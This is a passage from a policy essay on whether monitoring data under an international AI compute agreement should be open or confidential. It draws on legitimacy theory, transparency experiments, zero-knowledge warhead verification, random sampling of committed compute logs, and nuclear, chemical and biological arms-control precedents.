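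Distrust also makes good news less convincing, which matters because a successful agreement would mostly produce findings that nobody had cheated. If a listener trusts the secretariat to be impartial and it makes no accusation, the listener's estimated chance of a violation falls from 10% to about 1%. If the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the secretariat would clear the country whatever the evidence, the estimate falls only to about 4%. That may be tolerable for a minor rule, but a government that fears a rival's hidden training run could decide that 4% is too much and start a run of its own.

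Some governments will reject an accusation however good the evidence is, because they depend on the accused or do not want to pay for sanctions. Open data can take away an excuse for doing so, but these governments can still refuse to act.

### Reasons owed to those who have to comply

Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a Japanese laboratory might have to stop a training run because of a finding that it could not examine. Buchanan and Keohane ask when an international institution has the right to make such demands. In their account, a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply whether or not they approve of the particular rule. Someone who joins a club and promises to follow its rules has such a reason, even for a rule that seems pointless. The laboratory would similarly have to accept the finding because the secretariat had made it, so it would matter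 a great deal what entitled the secretariat to that deference.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of governments is not enough to make an international institution legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and even democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane also think it unrealistic to demand a global democracy, since the world has no shared public life in which to conduct one. Their standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution should also avoid serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. Finally, outsiders need enough information to judge whether it does these things and to challenge its aims.

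They distinguish narrow from broad transparency. Narrow transparency serves those who already hold the institution to account. They should get information at a reasonable cost and in a form they can understand, and they must be willing to use it. Broad transparency also serves people who may dispute who should hold the institution to account, and by what standard. It requires the institution to justify at least its most controversial and consequential policies in public and to give critics a timely chance to respond.

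The difference matters because an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane cite the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. The technical body in the draft treaty would answer to the United States and China in much the same way. Those two governments would get transparency in the narrow sense, but the body would be transparent to almost nobody in the broad sense, so the draft falls well short of this standard.

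Buchanan and Keohane say that outsiders may presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they need. They compare this with a used car whose seller will not let a mechanic examine it. The comparison has the same weakness as the unravelling argument, since a mechanic who inspects a car does not learn how to build a better one. It works better for information about the secretariat itself. The secretariat could publish its rules, its past error rates and a list of who had seen which categories of data, while revealing little about its members' secrets. It might still have to withhold some of its methods, because they could help a cheat.

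Their presumption in favour of transparency is very strong but rebuttable. They reason that the public can correct the harms of too much openness through deeper discussion, but has no democratic remedy for secret decisions by unaccountable officials. This is the weakest step in the argument when applied to AI monitoring data, because discussion cannot undo a leak that gives a rival a laboratory's model weights. The argument is much stronger for disclosing the reasons behind a finding, which a secretariat could often publish in outline.

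A defender of the draft treaty could also cite an exception that Buchanan and Keohane allow. They accept that an institution can fail one or two of their substantive conditions and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and the institution is able and willing to correct the failing. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI development to end in catastrophe may think an AI agreement qualifies. But the exception applies to the conditions on benefits, justice and integrity, so it does not clearly excuse secrecy, and a body that outsiders cannot examine will struggle to show that it intends to improve.

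Brinkmann (2023) raises a more basic objection in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*. He argues that ordinary people may be unable to find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate, partly because injustice can make power illegitimate and can be hard to detect. If so, a secret body might have the right to be believed even though no outsider could confirm that right. Outsiders would still have little reason to believe the body, and an AI agreement depends on their believing it.

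### Does openness make people accept decisions?

Perceived legitimacy is easier to test, because researchers can give randomly chosen groups different accounts of a decision and compare their reactions. In *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, Juhl and Hilpert (2019) told a representative panel in Germany that a hypothetical international agreement had been negotiated either openly or in secret, while keeping its content the same. Secrecy made approval almost 16% less likely, and it reduced support for both environmental and trade agreements.

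Juhl and Hilpert suggest that openness reassures people because members of parliament and journalists can watch for clauses that harm the public. They do not think people want to read the documents themselves. In 2012, the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, mainly because it was negotiated in secret and might affect individual freedoms.

Other experiments suggest that an explanation may do as much as full openness. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues told participants about new rules of conduct at a school. Some read the reasons for the rules, while others learned how the decision-makers had debated them. Only the reasons increased acceptance. In an earlier version of the work (2011), the researchers concluded that decision-makers could meet behind closed doors and still gain much legitimacy by explaining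 themselves carefully afterwards. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally, which would be a lot to expect of the Council in the draft AI treaty.

The subject of the decision also matters. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) found in an experiment with 1,032 participants that openness could increase acceptance, but less so when the decision involved trade-offs with human life and well-being. Decisions about dangerous AI could well involve such trade-offs.

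The experiment closest to verification was about three Dutch regulators, which oversee schools, health care and financial markets. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues gave each of 1,546 adults information about one of the regulators. A control group read only a general description. The other four groups learned about a decision on whether to punish a rule-breaker or show leniency, and three of these also learned how the regulator had decided, why, or both. Openness increased trust in the education and health regulators but had no significant effect for the financial regulator. Giving reasons raised trust noticeably more than other kinds of openness only for the education regulator. Each of the 15 combinations of regulator and information had only about 100 participants on average, so the study could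 have missed small differences.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which openness reduced legitimacy, especially on contested subjects. Esade's *Transparency and Trust in Government* summarises an online experiment in which transparency had no effect on people who said they already knew a lot about government. Among people who knew little about government and were inclined to distrust it, a low level of transparency made it seem less competent.

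Studies outside the laboratory look more favourable, but they are less reliable. In a systematic review, Ripamonti found that observational studies often link transparency with greater trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. Many of the observational studies measure transparency and trust using the same source, so someone who already likes the government may call it both open and trustworthy, which creates a link even if openness has no effect. The European Union tried openness on a large scale when it began to publish ministers' votes, widen access to documents and broadcast meetings. Naurin says in *Open procedures and public legitimacy* that too many other things were happening at the time to tell whether this made the EU more legitimate in Europeans' eyes.

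Together, the experiments support publishing reasoned findings more than publishing raw data. But they are an imperfect guide to an AI agreement, because a school that explains its rules does not usually face a hostile government that calls the explanation a lie. When a government does that, people may want evidence as well as reasons.

### Who would read the data, and how?

Opponents of open data reply that people can use it selectively. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable true facts. A rational buyer therefore assumes that the remaining facts are no more favourable than the least favourable one he has heard, but he still learns less than he would from the full set.

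An accuser could mislead people by choosing which genuine readings to show. Suppose that a data centre complying with the agreement publishes 1,000 power readings, and that 1% of them look suspicious by chance. A hostile government could show journalists those ten readings, which seem to reveal a hidden training run. The data centre's defenders could answer with the other 990, but only if the audience was willing to look at them. The accused could mislead people too, by presenting the ten days that look most innocent. Closing the records doesn't prevent this kind of selection, because the secretariat can also choose what it reports, and nobody outside can point to what is missing. With open records, an opponent can at least supply the omitted readings.

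Even if the records were published, few people could interpret them. Power readings and chip logs mean little to most legislators, and many of the engineers who understand them work for the companies under inspection or their competitors. Buchanan and Keohane would answer that the public can rely on a division of labour, in which some groups collect information and others interpret it. Each audience then needs only one competent group that it trusts. A suspicious Congress might trust only American engineers, and Beijing only Chinese ones, so a single panel of experts may not be enough. Better AI tools could let many more groups analyse the logs, but Daley warns that they would also help a rival extract the secrets.

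## The case for secret data and checkable findings

Advocates of a third view think outsiders can often check a finding without seeing the data behind it, contrary to what the two arguments so far assume. They would keep the raw monitoring data closed and aim for checkable findings, which someone who does not trust the secretariat can test for themselves. Some of their methods are institutional, such as public rules about secrecy and a panel of experts that both sides trust. Others come from physics and cryptography and let an inspector confirm a fact about an object or a record without seeing it. All of these methods still require trust in something, whether a group of people, a device or a random draw, so they help only if the doubters find that easier to trust than the secretariat's word.

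### Secret data, public rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. Unmarked police cars, for example, would be useless if the police published their positions. Thompson responds by separating the secret from the decision to keep it. In his view, the police may hide the positions if citizens and their representatives have openly debated whether to have such cars, and on what terms. Officials may not conclude in private that citizens would agree if asked.

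The public can exercise this control by approving a type of secret in advance, without knowing the particulars, or by learning the particulars later and judging the officials then. However, a debate about a general rule can miss abuses that appear only in particular cases, and later disclosure may come after the harm.

Legislatures could debate a rule for an AI agreement that makes chip totals public, keeps workload logs closed for ten years, and lets a panel open them sooner if the secretariat alleges a violation. Delayed release would let historians test old findings, but it would come too late for a government deciding how to respond to a hidden training run. Even the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which shares almost all the data with two governments and almost none with anyone else, could meet much of Thompson's condition if legislatures openly debated and approved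 its rules on access.

Thompson's argument concerns a democracy and its own citizens. Chinese citizens could not debate such a rule freely, and a Japanese laboratory's government might have had no part in writing it. The argument also addresses only normative legitimacy, which here means whether the secretariat has the right to keep its files closed. An outsider who accepts that right still cannot check whether a particular finding is true.

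### Error rates, dissents and a trusted panel

A secretariat could publish its error rates without releasing its files, but a distrustful government would want to measure those rates for itself. To do so, each country could plant false entries in its own logs after giving a neutral party a sealed list of them. If the inspectors found 90 of 100 planted entries, their true detection rate would probably lie between 83% and 94%. If they raised no alarm over 100 honest entries, their false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. A country could check these figures because it would know which entries it had planted. However, the figures would only measure how well the inspectors detected tricks that the countries had thought of and were willing to reveal.

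The most sensitive work could go to the jointly trusted panel that Daley proposes. He wants the parties to agree in advance on the scenarios used to test the monitoring system. He also wants the tests' funders disclosed and an independent team to be able to repeat the tests.

Members who disagreed with the panel's findings could publish their reasons in outline. If an accused country's own nominees signed the finding against it, a listener would have much less reason to suspect bias. In the earlier example, reducing the suspected chance of bias from 30% to 5% raised belief in an accusation from 24% to 51%. A dissent can also help by identifying the disputed step. If two members objected to the assumed chip speed, outside engineers could examine that assumption without the logs. But a government could order its nominees to dissent from every unwelcome finding, and their votes would then be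 uninformative. To make this harder, each side could choose the other's members from a longer list of candidates, and members could serve fixed terms.

Rival powers have rarely delegated inspection in this way. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, they did so in 53% of cases, while 26% used a body set up by the treaty and 21% used an existing outside body. A joint panel for Washington and Beijing would therefore be unusual, and its members could still leak the secrets they learned.

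### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Disarmament experts face an extreme version of this problem. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle a nuclear warhead want to know that the warhead is real, but the country can't let them learn its design. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the warhead matches one the inspectors already accept as genuine.

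The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the warhead and count how many reach each detector behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that adding the genuine warhead's count brings every detector to the same total. With three detectors and a total of 100, the numbers might be as follows.

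| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead (secret) | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Preloaded count (secret) | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Final reading for a genuine warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final reading for a fake that lets through 30, 90 and 50 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The inspectors see only the final readings. A genuine warhead gives 100 at every detector, which they could have predicted without measuring, so they learn nothing about its design. A reading other than 100 at detector B exposes the fake.

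An owner could try to cheat by preloading 70, 10 and 50, which would make the fake read 100 at every detector. The protocol therefore requires two sets of detectors that are supposed to have identical preloads. After the owner has prepared them, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the new one. If the owner has fitted both sets to the fake, the accepted warhead produces a reading of 80 at detector B instead of 100. If the owner has fitted only one, the fake has a 50% chance of passing, because the inspectors must happen to use that set on it. The chance of cheating undetected falls to about 3% over five rounds with fresh detectors, and to 0.1% over ten.

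Random variation in neutron counts could also reveal the secret. If the preload at detector A were always exactly 70, only the 30 neutrons from the warhead would vary, and inspectors could estimate that number from the scatter in the readings. So the owner lets the preloads vary in the same way as neutron counts. Every reading then scatters around 100 by about 10, whatever the warhead contributed. A reading of 120 could therefore be chance, but if the expected total were 10,000, the same fake would produce about 12,000, and the excess of 2,000 would be 20 times the usual scatter of 100.

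The inspectors still have to trust that the comparison warhead is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) mentions taking one from a deployed weapon that the inspectors pick at random. The owner also takes a risk, because a misaligned genuine warhead would give uneven readings that reveal something about its shape.

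Kowitt and colleagues built equipment for a related method, in which a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness masks the measurement. They were concerned about the electronics because digital equipment contains millions of parts too small for X-ray inspection, and any of them might record the secret or falsify the result. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The inspectors see neutron counts in two energy bands. In a test, the ratio between the two counts was about 0.37 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine item, and 0.48 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a hoax. The difference was several times the measurement error.

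The test also showed how hard it is to keep such a system simple. On one day the neutron source drifted, and the team corrected for this with a digital recorder, the kind of device they had designed the circuit to avoid. They expect to replace the recorder with another analogue circuit. They also acknowledge that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and that their work does not cover the detector or the neutron source.

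AI inspectors could use comparison to confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested. But they cannot recognise a forbidden training run this way, because lawful runs differ from one another and none can serve as a standard the way the accepted warhead does.

### Opening a compute log at random

For training runs, inspectors could check a random sample of a laboratory's records. The laboratory would first commit to a log of everything its chips did by publishing the log's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint or work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. Someone could still guess a short entry and test the guess, so the laboratory would add a long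 random number to each entry.

The laboratory can publish one fingerprint for the whole log instead of one for each entry. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one remains. To prove later that a particular entry was in a log of about a million, it would supply that entry and 20 other fingerprints, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

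The inspectors would learn which entries to open only after publication. A public lottery draw could determine the choice, so neither side would control it. The inspectors would then test the opened entries against other evidence, for example by rerunning the same work on a computer that both sides trusted.

If 2% of the log's entries are false and inspectors open 150 at random, the chance that all 150 are accurate is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of opening at least one false entry. This holds whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million, because the chance depends on the share of entries that are false. Publishing the method does not help a cheat much, because a cheat who knows that inspectors will open 150 entries still does not know which ones.

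However, the share of false entries falls as a data centre grows, because the same hidden run takes up less of its capacity. The table shows how many entries inspectors would have to open for a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations in a year's log. The numbers are calculated for H100 chips working at full speed, with each entry covering the same amount of computation. If entries could cover different amounts, a cheat could put the whole run into one entry.

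| Chips in the data centre | Share of the year's computation that the run takes | Entries to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2% | about 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | about 930 |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | about 9,350 |

These figures also assume that the inspectors recognise every false entry they open. If they recognised only half, opening 150 entries would give them a 78% chance of catching a cheat who had falsified 2% of the entries.

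The public could check that the laboratory had not altered the log since publishing the fingerprint and that the draw had followed the rules. Only the inspectors would see what the opened entries contained, so the public could not check that part. A laboratory might object even to inspectors seeing them, because 150 entries might hold valuable secrets.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a system that would keep the opened entries from the inspectors too. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record its traffic. The laboratory would keep the recordings, and the inspectors would receive only fingerprints of them. When the inspectors challenged a random sample, the laboratory would feed the originals into a secure computing facility with no outside connection, which would return an answer in a format both sides had agreed. *Fingerprinting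 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such devices on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. Recording the traffic this way is a major improvement on a log that the laboratory writes itself, because a false entry would also have to match the recorded traffic.

### What the sample misses

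A sample cannot reveal chips that nobody logged. If a country declares nine data centres and hides a tenth, inspectors could open every entry from the nine and find nothing wrong. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the estimate that verifiers can detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips comes from a single analysis, and that researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment. At full speed, 10,000 such chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Sampling therefore needs a reliable count of chips alongside it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer could spread a training run across many small sites.

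Inspectors would also have to deal with honest errors. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might result from cheating, a faulty program or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a computer's memory. If one honest entry in 1,000 failed its check, an honest laboratory that opened 150 entries a month would have an 83% chance of at least one mismatch within a year. The agreement would soon collapse if rivals treated each mismatch as a violation, but if they accepted every claim of a malfunction, a cheat could make the same excuse.

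The parties could agree to make an accusation only after three mismatches in one month. An honest laboratory would reach that number in about one month in 2,000, but the chance of catching the laboratory with 2% false entries would fall from 95% to 58%. Cankaya uses the rule that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss would therefore have to be about 1.7 times the gain, instead of only slightly larger. It might be better to respond to a single mismatch by opening more entries. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a verdict of either error or malice.

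### Filterability and the measurement of leaks

A country that doubts a finding can be reassured by checking it, but the inspected country needs assurance that the others have learned only what the agreement allows. Daley's filterability requirement addresses this. The secretariat would state what each channel could reveal beyond compliance and which adversary it had in mind. It would test how much information leaked when someone asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data, and it would limit how long it kept any data. The inspected country could audit what the secretariat had collected, kept and passed on.

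Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. He takes this as evidence that engineers can measure leakage, but not that they can control it across a whole agreement when the adversary is a state. He says it is still "conjecture" that monitoring of large AI clusters can achieve filterability against such an adversary. No safeguard on the secretariat's own channels can limit what intelligence services infer from other sources.

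A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, but repeated questions add up. If inspectors may ask 80 questions in a session, they can learn at most 80 bits, which is far too little to reconstruct a model. Over 250 sessions a year, they could learn up to 20,000 bits, equivalent to about a page of text. A page could describe the most valuable ideas in a training method, though inspectors would need to choose their questions well to learn that much. Adding random noise to published totals can blur these details, but it also blurs small violations.

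*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that examines confidential material inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The auditor would answer questions that need judgement, which ordinary cryptographic proofs handle badly, and sign its results without releasing the material. For difficult questions, one version sends requests to an outside model such as GPT or Gemini. The inspected party would then have to trust the company running that model as well as the enclave.

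Companies have begun to try such methods with partners they trust. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its Gemini models against confidential benchmarks, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The arrangement keeps the questions inside a protected environment so developers cannot later train a model on them. In an agreement between rival states, the same technology would have to withstand a participant trying to break it.

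### Where zero knowledge stops

Zero-knowledge proofs suit calculations. If a laboratory has committed to an accurate log, it can in principle prove, without showing any entry, that no run exceeded the threshold. Proving every step of a large AI computation takes a lot of additional computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces this work by sampling within a single computation. The developer commits to the intermediate steps, and the checker opens a few of them. The checker sees the opened values, but the paper suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could replace them.

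Many checks also depend on a measurement or a person's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can provide zero knowledge for all checks of this kind. In one example, a company tells a buyer it has a drug molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests. The company could have invented the results unless the buyer asks the laboratory about that molecule, but to ask, the buyer has to reveal which molecule it is. The proof uses an artificial case in which the test results are random, so it does not rule out privacy for every practical check.

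The company can get around the theorem if the laboratory digitally signs each result. It can then prove that it holds genuine signed results that meet the standard, without revealing the molecule. The buyer has to trust the laboratory to sign only true results and to guard its signing key. In an AI agreement, the signer might be a power meter or an expert who judges whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. Rival governments would have to agree on the meter or expert, so a proof about dangerous abilities might still need a trusted panel to supply the judgements.

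A proof also cannot fix a poor test, since a developer could prove that its model had passed a test that measured the wrong thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts could validate the neutron measurements under the 1987 missile treaty against objective standards, but it finds no comparable method for detecting the harm an AI system might cause before it happens. This is one reason the third view works better for compute thresholds than for limits on what models can do.

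### Can doubters trust the proof?

Even if few people understand such proofs, each audience needs only one group of experts that it trusts, as with open records. American and Chinese engineers could each write their own checking software and run it on the same published fingerprints, without relying on each other. Harack and colleagues' best practices include transparent infrastructure with secret test content, which would let critics study the system without seeing the data.

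This reply works only if outsiders can repeat the check. The warhead protocol convinces the inspectors because they know they chose the detectors at random. Someone who suspected both governments of staging the inspection would learn nothing from a row of identical readings. A public lottery draw partly solves this problem for the log. Making the sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI* secure without a live exchange between developer and checker is still an open problem.

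Another objection is that someone may have compromised the hardware. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chip makers to keep out foreign governments, or even their own, and so does not rely on their enclaves alone. Each side would treat every digital chip it had not made as compromised. Processors from different sources would repeat the same calculation, and any difference in their results would raise an alarm. Both sides would need to trust only simple analogue parts that they could inspect, along with the guards, cameras and cabling around the site.

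An attacker could rehearse on a copy of the system for years before touching the real one. Cankaya replies that an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to defeat every layer of defence on every attempt. If four layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting an attack, together they would detect 94%. But a flaw shared by all four could reduce this to 50% or less. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for experts to criticise, so its security against a state is still a matter of argument.

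No proof can determine how much risk a government should accept, and this is the hardest objection to answer with engineering. Daley argues that zero-knowledge methods can limit what a check reveals but cannot settle which remaining risks Washington or Beijing should tolerate. In the example with 2% false entries, inspectors could raise the chance of detection from 95% to 99% by opening 228 entries instead of 150, and to 99.9% by opening 342. Opponents of an agreement could reject any of these figures, much as American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a number between three and seven inspections in 1963.

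Supporters can reply that a stated risk is easier to negotiate over than a suspicion about the secretariat's motives. Daley wants the parties to test what their monitoring can detect before their positions harden, and to base any later demand for access on the results. That would help governments whose doubts are about the log. A government that thinks one hidden run could give its rival a lasting monopoly would worry more about chips the log doesn't cover, and opening every entry would not reassure it about those chips.

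## Does confidentiality bring in firms and powerful states?

A method for checking a laboratory's log is useful only if the laboratory keeps a log and its government lets inspectors see it. Defenders of confidentiality predict that laboratories and governments will cooperate if their secrets are safe. Confidentiality might help persuade them to join an agreement, hand over information or be candid, but success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A government can join and then send little data, as Russia did when some of its nuclear monitoring stations stopped transmitting after an explosion in 2019. It can also submit a required declaration but leave out the embarrassing parts, as Syria did when it declared its chemical weapons in 2013.

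### Intelligence for nuclear inspectors

The best statistical evidence is about handing over information, and it comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until 1991, the agency's inspectors mostly checked sites and materials that governments had declared. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme. They needed leads to find undeclared sites elsewhere, but intelligence services held most of them and feared exposing their sources.

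Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation for *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their theory of disclosure dilemmas predicts the increase in sharing, but the fall in suspected facilities matters more because the purpose of sharing intelligence is to stop countries from building weapons.

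A fall in the number of suspected secret facilities is also hard to interpret. Suppose there are 20 secret facilities and each has a 40% chance of attracting suspicion, so governments suspect eight. Sharing more intelligence should raise that chance, say to 60%, and the count to 12. If the chance does rise to 60% but the count falls to six, only ten facilities are left, so the true number has halved while the count has fallen by a quarter. But countries that know the agency receives intelligence may also hide their work better. If that lowers the chance of suspicion to 30%, governments would suspect six of the original 20, and nothing would have improved.

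In the same period, the Cold War ended, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to inspection, and the agency gained wider rights of access. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of suspected facilities even if the agency had not protected its files better. Governments may also have shared more because they had learned from Iraq how much the inspectors were missing. The study is good evidence that protection and sharing increased together, but weaker evidence of how much the protection contributed.

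Protecting an accuser's sources also does not keep the accused state in the agreement. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea in a closed meeting, and asked to inspect the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Acton (*International Verification and Intelligence*, 2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for both inspectors and intelligence services. One risk is that the governments with the best intelligence steer the inspectors. Secrecy can also spread beyond the sources it was meant to protect. Hibbs (*Intel Inside*, 2012) reports that specialists had spent a decade changing the agency's inspection system without explaining the changes even to its member states.

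The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia partly solved this problem by holding more hearings behind closed doors and letting prosecutors use intelligence as a lead to other evidence. Carnegie and Carson note that these practices later influenced the design of the International Criminal Court. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly follow up a tip about a hidden data centre by visiting the site and collecting their own evidence, which would not expose the informant.

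A laboratory that opened its training logs would be disclosing its own secrets, unlike the governments in all these cases, which mostly disclosed secrets about somebody else.

### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began to sign in 1993, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors into commercial plants, because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be converted into mustard agent in a single step. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) that American companies worried most about losing trade secrets, because the inspection teams would include people from rival countries and competing economies. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of the world's capacity.

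The treaty addresses this worry in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which binds the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government can mark any information about itself as confidential. The OPCW may publish only general information about how the treaty is working, unless the country concerned agrees to release more. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave. A government also gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee gains access to its confidential information. But the OPCW is not liable for damage if an employee leaks it.

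Under the annex, all member governments, not just the secretariat, routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on the results of verification. Many more governments see this basic information than would under the draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which shares everything with two governments.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978, about 14 years before negotiators finished the treaty, so the annex does not explain the industry's initial support. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the companies supported a ban because they no longer made chemical weapons, wanted to influence the text, and feared for their reputation if they opposed it. Public anger about napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had shown them how much military work could hurt their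 image. After the First World War, when part of the industry was heavily involved in making chemical weapons, the industry had successfully lobbied the Senate against a treaty banning their use.

Confidentiality was therefore more a condition of the industry's support than the reason for it. From 1989, companies met negotiators regularly in Geneva and helped to write the inspection rules. Under these rules, for example, companies can cover sensitive equipment, and routine visits to most kinds of plant have a time limit. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the threat of espionage was manageable with such preparation, and that inspections might add only slightly to it because spies already had many other ways to steal trade secrets.

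In 1991, the chemical industry even asked for more inspections. It proposed that inspectors choose at random from all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden beyond the mostly Western plants that handled the listed chemicals. The US government first favoured the idea, then realised it would expose some highly sensitive military facilities and negotiated a narrower rule. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, military secrets were a much greater problem in the negotiations than trade secrets.

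The United States joined the treaty in 1997 but limited what it would hand over, even though the treaty had strong confidentiality rules. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

### The inspection protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Its members tried to add one in negotiations that began in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not improve the ability to verify compliance.

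Drug companies had raised similar objections. *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, published by the BWPP, a network that campaigns against biological weapons, quotes a 1998 position paper in which the industry's American trade association warned of lost proprietary information and damaged reputations. The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that the industry would accept extensive declarations and inspections prompted by a specific suspicion, but not random or routine visits.

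Biological secrets are unusually easy to carry away. According to a 1999 American law quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2016), one strain of bacteria can represent a large proportion of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Mahley added that even innocent-looking details can be valuable. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and an ordinary arrangement of equipment may be what makes the plant efficient. A company that covered up everything sensitive might look guilty, and it could clear itself of a false accusation only by giving up the secrets it was protecting.

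Yet Rosenberg wrote in *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the American rejection, that the draft protected companies better than the chemical treaty did. Inspectors could not take samples on ordinary visits, the host country controlled what they saw, and declarations did not have to contain confidential information. The draft exempted most drug plants from declaration. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits, and all of them concluded that companies could protect their secrets. European drug companies, many of them branches of the same multinationals, had worked with governments that supported the protocol.

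American drug and biotechnology companies had also supported the chemical treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists their two main trade associations among the treaty's backers. If the strength of the confidentiality rules had decided the matter, the same companies and government should have found the biological protocol easier to accept. Rosenberg advocated the protocol, but Mahley himself had told Congress a year earlier that inspections under the chemical treaty had shown that confidential information could be protected.

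The result differed partly because Washington expected to gain less. Mahley argued that chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, whereas the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant biological facilities, and the list kept changing. Suppose a country has 10,000 such facilities, declares 500 and receives 20 random visits a year. Each declared facility has a 4% chance of a visit in any year, and the 9,500 undeclared facilities have none. Even a small risk to secrets can outweigh such a limited benefit.

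Rosenberg replies that the protocol was meant to raise suspicions for others to pursue and to stop a weapons programme from hiding in a declared commercial plant, not to catch every cheat. She also points out that the United States itself had asked for many of the provisions that weakened the text. Mahley answered that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.

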